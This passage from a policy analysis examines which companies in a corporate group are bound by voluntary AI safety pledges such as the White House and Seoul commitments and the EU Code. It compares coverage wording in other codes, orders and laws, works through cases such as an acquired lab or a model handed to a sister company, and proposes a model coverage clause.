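If a promise binds only the company that made it, a lab that a signatory buys would be permanently excluded. This narrow reading offers certainty, because the list of signatories would change only with a new announcement. But it would reward a signatory for buying a frontier lab instead of building one, and for leaving its most dangerous work there. Few people who heard the promises in 2023 or 2024 would have expected that. For the White House and Seoul commitments, the most defensible answer is to cover the acquired lab immediately but give it some time to comply.

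The answer is different under the EU Code, where a signature covers the models its signatory provides. If the start-up continues to offer its own models under its own name, it remains their provider, so the buyer's signature doesn't cover them, though the start-up can sign for itself. Once the buyer releases a model as its own, the buyer is the provider and its signature applies. The Code therefore has a definite test for integration, which applies to each model separately.

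All of this assumes that the signatory is the buyer. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described SpaceX as highly likely to buy Cursor, a coding tool, for $60 billion, because SpaceX had agreed to pay $10 billion in fees if it cancelled. If SpaceX owned Cursor directly, the Seoul promise wouldn't cover Cursor, which would only be a sister company of the signatory, the business that used to be xAI. If SpaceX put Cursor under that business instead, the promise would probably cover it, because the signatory would control it.

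## Wording that would make coverage clear

The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code do not make clear which companies in a corporate group they cover. Some other codes, orders and laws solve this problem in a sentence or two, and governments could borrow much of that wording for their next AI pledge.

### Naming the company and its services

The EU's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) is a separate voluntary code for online platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers. According to the European Commission, each organisation signs it by filling in a "subscription document". Under the code, signatories accept the commitments relevant to the services "they and their subsidiaries offer". They also specify which services each commitment covers and explain why they have left any out.

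In its January 2025 document, Google (2025) names the signatory as Google Ireland Limited and shortens this to "Google", so the short name refers to one Irish company. Google lists three services (Google advertising, Search and YouTube) and accepts or declines the code measure by measure. For example, it accepts Measure 1.3, on showing advertisers where their ads appear, but declines Measure 1.2, on stricter rules about who can earn money from ads.

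This clears up most of the ambiguity of "Google" on the AI lists. It also shows that what a subsidiaries clause covers depends on which company signs. Google Ireland's subsidiaries don't include its American parents, so "they and their subsidiaries" wouldn't cover the rest of the group. Readers know YouTube is included because Google listed it.

In 2022, Microsoft accepted commitments on LinkedIn's behalf. In January 2025, LinkedIn (2025) filed separately for LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company, in a document that "supersedes and replaces in full" those earlier commitments. Similar wording in an AI pledge would settle which promise applies when one signatory buys another.

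LinkedIn and Microsoft are also listed as separate signatories to the Munich accord of February 2024, in which technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. MeriTalk's list of the 20 original signatories includes Google but not YouTube, and Microsoft and LinkedIn but not GitHub. The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) has no clause on affiliates, so the separate listing of LinkedIn leaves it unclear whether Microsoft's signature covers its other subsidiaries, such as GitHub.

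The accord applies only to "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", and excludes models intended for research or mainly for business customers. A developer could therefore take a model out of scope by moving it from a public service to a sister company that sells only to businesses.

LinkedIn also signed an EU code on hate speech separately, joining its parent, Microsoft (Reuters, *LinkedIn signs up to EU code against online hate speech*, 2021). These separate signatures slightly weaken the case that Microsoft's Seoul signature covers LinkedIn, because they show that the two companies could sign separately when they wanted to. But Microsoft's 2022 document shows that it sometimes makes promises on LinkedIn's behalf.

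### Reaching subsidiaries and successors

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary scheme on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Under its *Business application handbook*, a company's commitment applies "to all subsidiaries, local branches and country offices". A subsidiary is a company whose parent "can dominate the decision-making process" on its financial and operating policies.

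According to the UN Global Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, when the chief executive of a group's top company signs, the Compact lists only the parent and assumes that every subsidiary takes part. A subsidiary can also join on its own, whether or not its parent has joined. After a merger, the Compact removes any participant that no longer exists as a separate entity, and its handbook has no rule passing the commitment to the surviving company.

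US consent orders, which are settlements between a company and a regulator, cover the company's successors. The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which concerns Facebook's handling of personal data, defines "Respondent" as Facebook and "its successors and assigns" (an assign is someone who receives rights or duties by transfer). The definition also covers Facebook acting through any subsidiary, affiliate "or other device that it directly or indirectly controls".

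For the parts on Facebook's privacy programme, the order replaces the general definition with a list of two companies, Facebook and WhatsApp Inc., and their successors and assigns. On a literal reading, if Facebook bought another company in 2021, the general definition would cover what Facebook did through that company from the first day. The list would not include the new company unless it became a successor to one of the two.

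For 20 years, Facebook must also report changes in its structure within 14 days, including the "creation, merger, sale, or dissolution" of a subsidiary, parent or affiliate whose activities fall under the order. For the first five years, it must give a copy of the order to any business that results from such a change and get a signed acknowledgement. Another clause requires safeguards for personal data that Facebook shares with affiliates it owns. Of these precedents, that clause is the closest to sharing a model with a related company.

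The order can use a phrase like "successors and assigns" because the order is legally enforceable. The same phrase would have less force in a voluntary pledge, since a buyer could fairly say that only the seller had agreed to it. The seller can instead promise not to complete a sale until the buyer has also accepted the pledge.

### Counting affiliates without binding them

California's SB 53 defines related companies more broadly than any of the other texts. It defines an affiliate as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" a given person, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces.

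But the act uses affiliates to measure a developer's size, not to decide who has the duties. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates "collectively had annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million" in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). The large developer itself must publish a safety framework and comply with it (Mayer Brown, 2025).

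Suppose a lab with revenue of $40 million has trained a frontier model. Its parent has revenue of $700 million and its sister company $100 million. Their combined revenue is $840 million, so the lab is a large developer. The parent and the sister have no framework duty unless they train a frontier model themselves. Counting revenue this way prevents a group from avoiding the rules by keeping its lab's revenue low, but it doesn't make the whole group responsible for the lab's models.

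If the parent had recently bought the lab, the lab would also become a large developer, though perhaps not immediately. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, and it is unclear from the quoted words whether the parent's revenue counts if the two companies weren't affiliates that year.

### Choices for a drafter

Two hard cases help compare the options. In the first, a signatory buys a lab that has never signed a commitment. In the second, a signatory gives a copy of its best model to a sister company. The table shows what each type of wording would achieve if a pledge used it alone.

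| Wording | Newly bought lab | Model given to a sister company | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the legal entity | Not covered | Sister not covered | The promise may reach very little |
| List the covered companies | Not covered until the signatory updates the list | Covered if the list includes the sister and she has agreed | The list goes out of date |
| Define covered companies by control | Covered from the day the deal closes | Covered only if the shared parent signs | Disputes about who has control |
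| Attach the promise to the model | Covered only if the wording includes acquired models | Covered if the sister must accept the promise first | Disputes about modified versions |
| Require notice of a change of control | Coverage stays the same, but outsiders learn of the deal | No effect, because control hasn't changed | Paperwork |
| Bind successors | No effect, because the lab isn't the signatory's successor | No effect unless the sister takes over the business | A buyer may refuse |

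Naming the legal entity that signs does little by itself, but the other wording choices depend on it. If a group's ultimate parent company signs and commits every company it controls, the commitment covers both an acquired lab and a sister company. For Google, Alphabet would have to sign, which would bring in Isomorphic Labs and Waymo. For xAI's former business, SpaceX would have to sign.

SB 53's inclusion of companies "under common control" works for adding up revenue, but not for a pledge that the parent won't sign. The signatory would be promising something it can't deliver, because it doesn't control its sister companies.

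Attaching the commitments to the model is a better way to cover a sister company. The signatory holds the weights, so it can refuse to hand them over until the sister company accepts the commitments. This adds some friction within the group, but much less than trying to give the sister company orders.

A notice requirement and a successor clause do little in these two cases but are more useful when the signatory itself changes. xAI's sale and two name changes would have been much easier to follow if the company had promised to announce how each affected its commitments.

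### Objections to broad coverage

A company might refuse to sign a promise that covers businesses it hasn't bought yet. The UN Global Compact is some evidence against this, since it covers all subsidiaries and has more than 20,000 business participants. But its principles are broad and it doesn't police participants' conduct, so a company can fairly easily agree to them on behalf of its whole group.

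In January 2025, the disinformation code was about to become part of the system for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reported that several companies then cut their commitments considerably, and that Google and LinkedIn dropped theirs on fact-checking.

LinkedIn complained in its document that some measures were out of proportion to its risks and that auditors would apply vague phrases too strictly, so the wording on subsidiaries probably wasn't the reason. LinkedIn seems to have worried more about legal consequences than about how many companies were covered. A government could therefore probably ask for group-wide coverage in a purely voluntary pledge without losing many signatories, but it might have more trouble once a regulator or auditor was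 involved.

A signatory may also lack control over a company it partly owns, even if it holds most of the shares. The UN Global Compact's test handles this fairly well because it depends on who can dominate decisions, not on the percentage of shares held. A signatory with influence but not control could promise to vote for compliance. A determined company could still avoid coverage by giving a friendly investor a veto, which is one reason to require public notice when control changes.

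A promise to test frontier models places no burden on a subsidiary that runs warehouses, because it has no such models. Promises about the organisation, such as sharing information about AI risks, would burden it more. The disinformation code allows exceptions if the signatory gives reasons, and LinkedIn's reasons show how such exceptions can grow. LinkedIn treats Measure 1.5 as inapplicable because it doesn't share advertising revenue with members, which anyone can check. It also declines Measure 1.1 as disproportionate, which is a matter of opinion. A drafter who wants only narrow exceptions should accept only reasons that anyone can check.

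However a voluntary pledge is worded, it can't stop a company from leaving. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew from the disinformation code in 2023, as The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds* noted. A pledge can at least require a company to announce that it is leaving.

### Matching promises to roles

Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the White House commitments, recommend tailoring each commitment either to specific companies or to one layer of the AI supply chain, such as businesses that train models or those that build products on them. Their example is the promise to protect model weights, which the White House also obtained from companies that largely don't develop models.

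This is a good argument against giving every company in a group the same duties, but a pledge can cover the whole group and still give each company different duties.

Assigning duties to specific companies can leave gaps when a corporate group moves work between them. Suppose a pledge makes a lab responsible for protecting its model weights, and the lab then moves them to a sister company's data centre. The sister company now holds the weights but has no duty to protect them. It would be safer to give the duty to whichever company holds the weights.

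The disinformation code already assigns some duties by activity. Measure 1.4 applies to signatories "responsible for the buying of advertising", so Google could decline it by saying that its advertising service sells ads. An AI pledge could similarly require the company that trains a model to assess its risks, the company that releases it to publish the safety report, and any company that stores the weights to protect them. The signatory should still be responsible for all of these duties, or each company could blame another when something goes wrong.

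### A model clause

The following clause was written for this reference and doesn't come from any existing pledge.

A model clause could read: "[Full legal name and company number] ('the Signatory') will keep these commitments and ensure that every company it controls, now or later, keeps them. Control means the power to direct a company's financial and operating policies. The commitments apply to every covered model that any of these companies develops, acquires or releases, and each company will carry out the commitments that match what it does with the model. A newly acquired company has 90 days to comply, but will not release another covered model until it does. Before a parent or sister company receives the weights of a covered model, the Signatory will obtain that company's public promise to keep the commitments for the model and any version made from it. Before a buyer or successor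 takes over the business that develops covered models, the Signatory will obtain the buyer's or successor's public acceptance of this clause. The Signatory will publish notice within 14 days of withdrawing, of any change in its name or control, and of any acquisition or transfer that this clause covers."

In Sentence 1, the full name and number identify one company. "Ensure" makes the signatory responsible for its subsidiaries without requiring them to sign. "Now or later" also covers a lab the signatory buys after signing. Governments should, where possible, ask the group's top company to sign.

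**Sentence 2** adapts the UN Global Compact's test. It leaves out minority stakes that bring no power over how a company is run.

In sentence 3, "acquires" covers models that a lab had finished before the group bought it, and "releases" covers a model that an outside firm built for the group. The second half of the sentence matches duties to roles, as Wang and colleagues advise.

**Sentence 4** gives a new subsidiary 90 days to adjust, though a drafter could reasonably choose 60 or 180. The ban on new releases stops the lab from using the delay to launch an untested model.

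**Sentence 5** deals with the sister company. If Google signed, Isomorphic Labs would have to accept the commitments for Gemini before Google could give it the model's weights. The phrase "any version made from it" sets no minimum amount of retraining, unlike the European Commission's one-third test, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

**Sentence 6** requires the buyer's own acceptance. If someone buys the signatory's shares instead, sentence 1 still binds the signatory.

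**Sentence 7** takes its deadline from the Facebook order, but makes the notice public so that outsiders can follow the changes.

A clause this broad could backfire under the White House's September 2023 wording, so the pledge would still have to define "covered model", preferably by comparing models with the industry's best.
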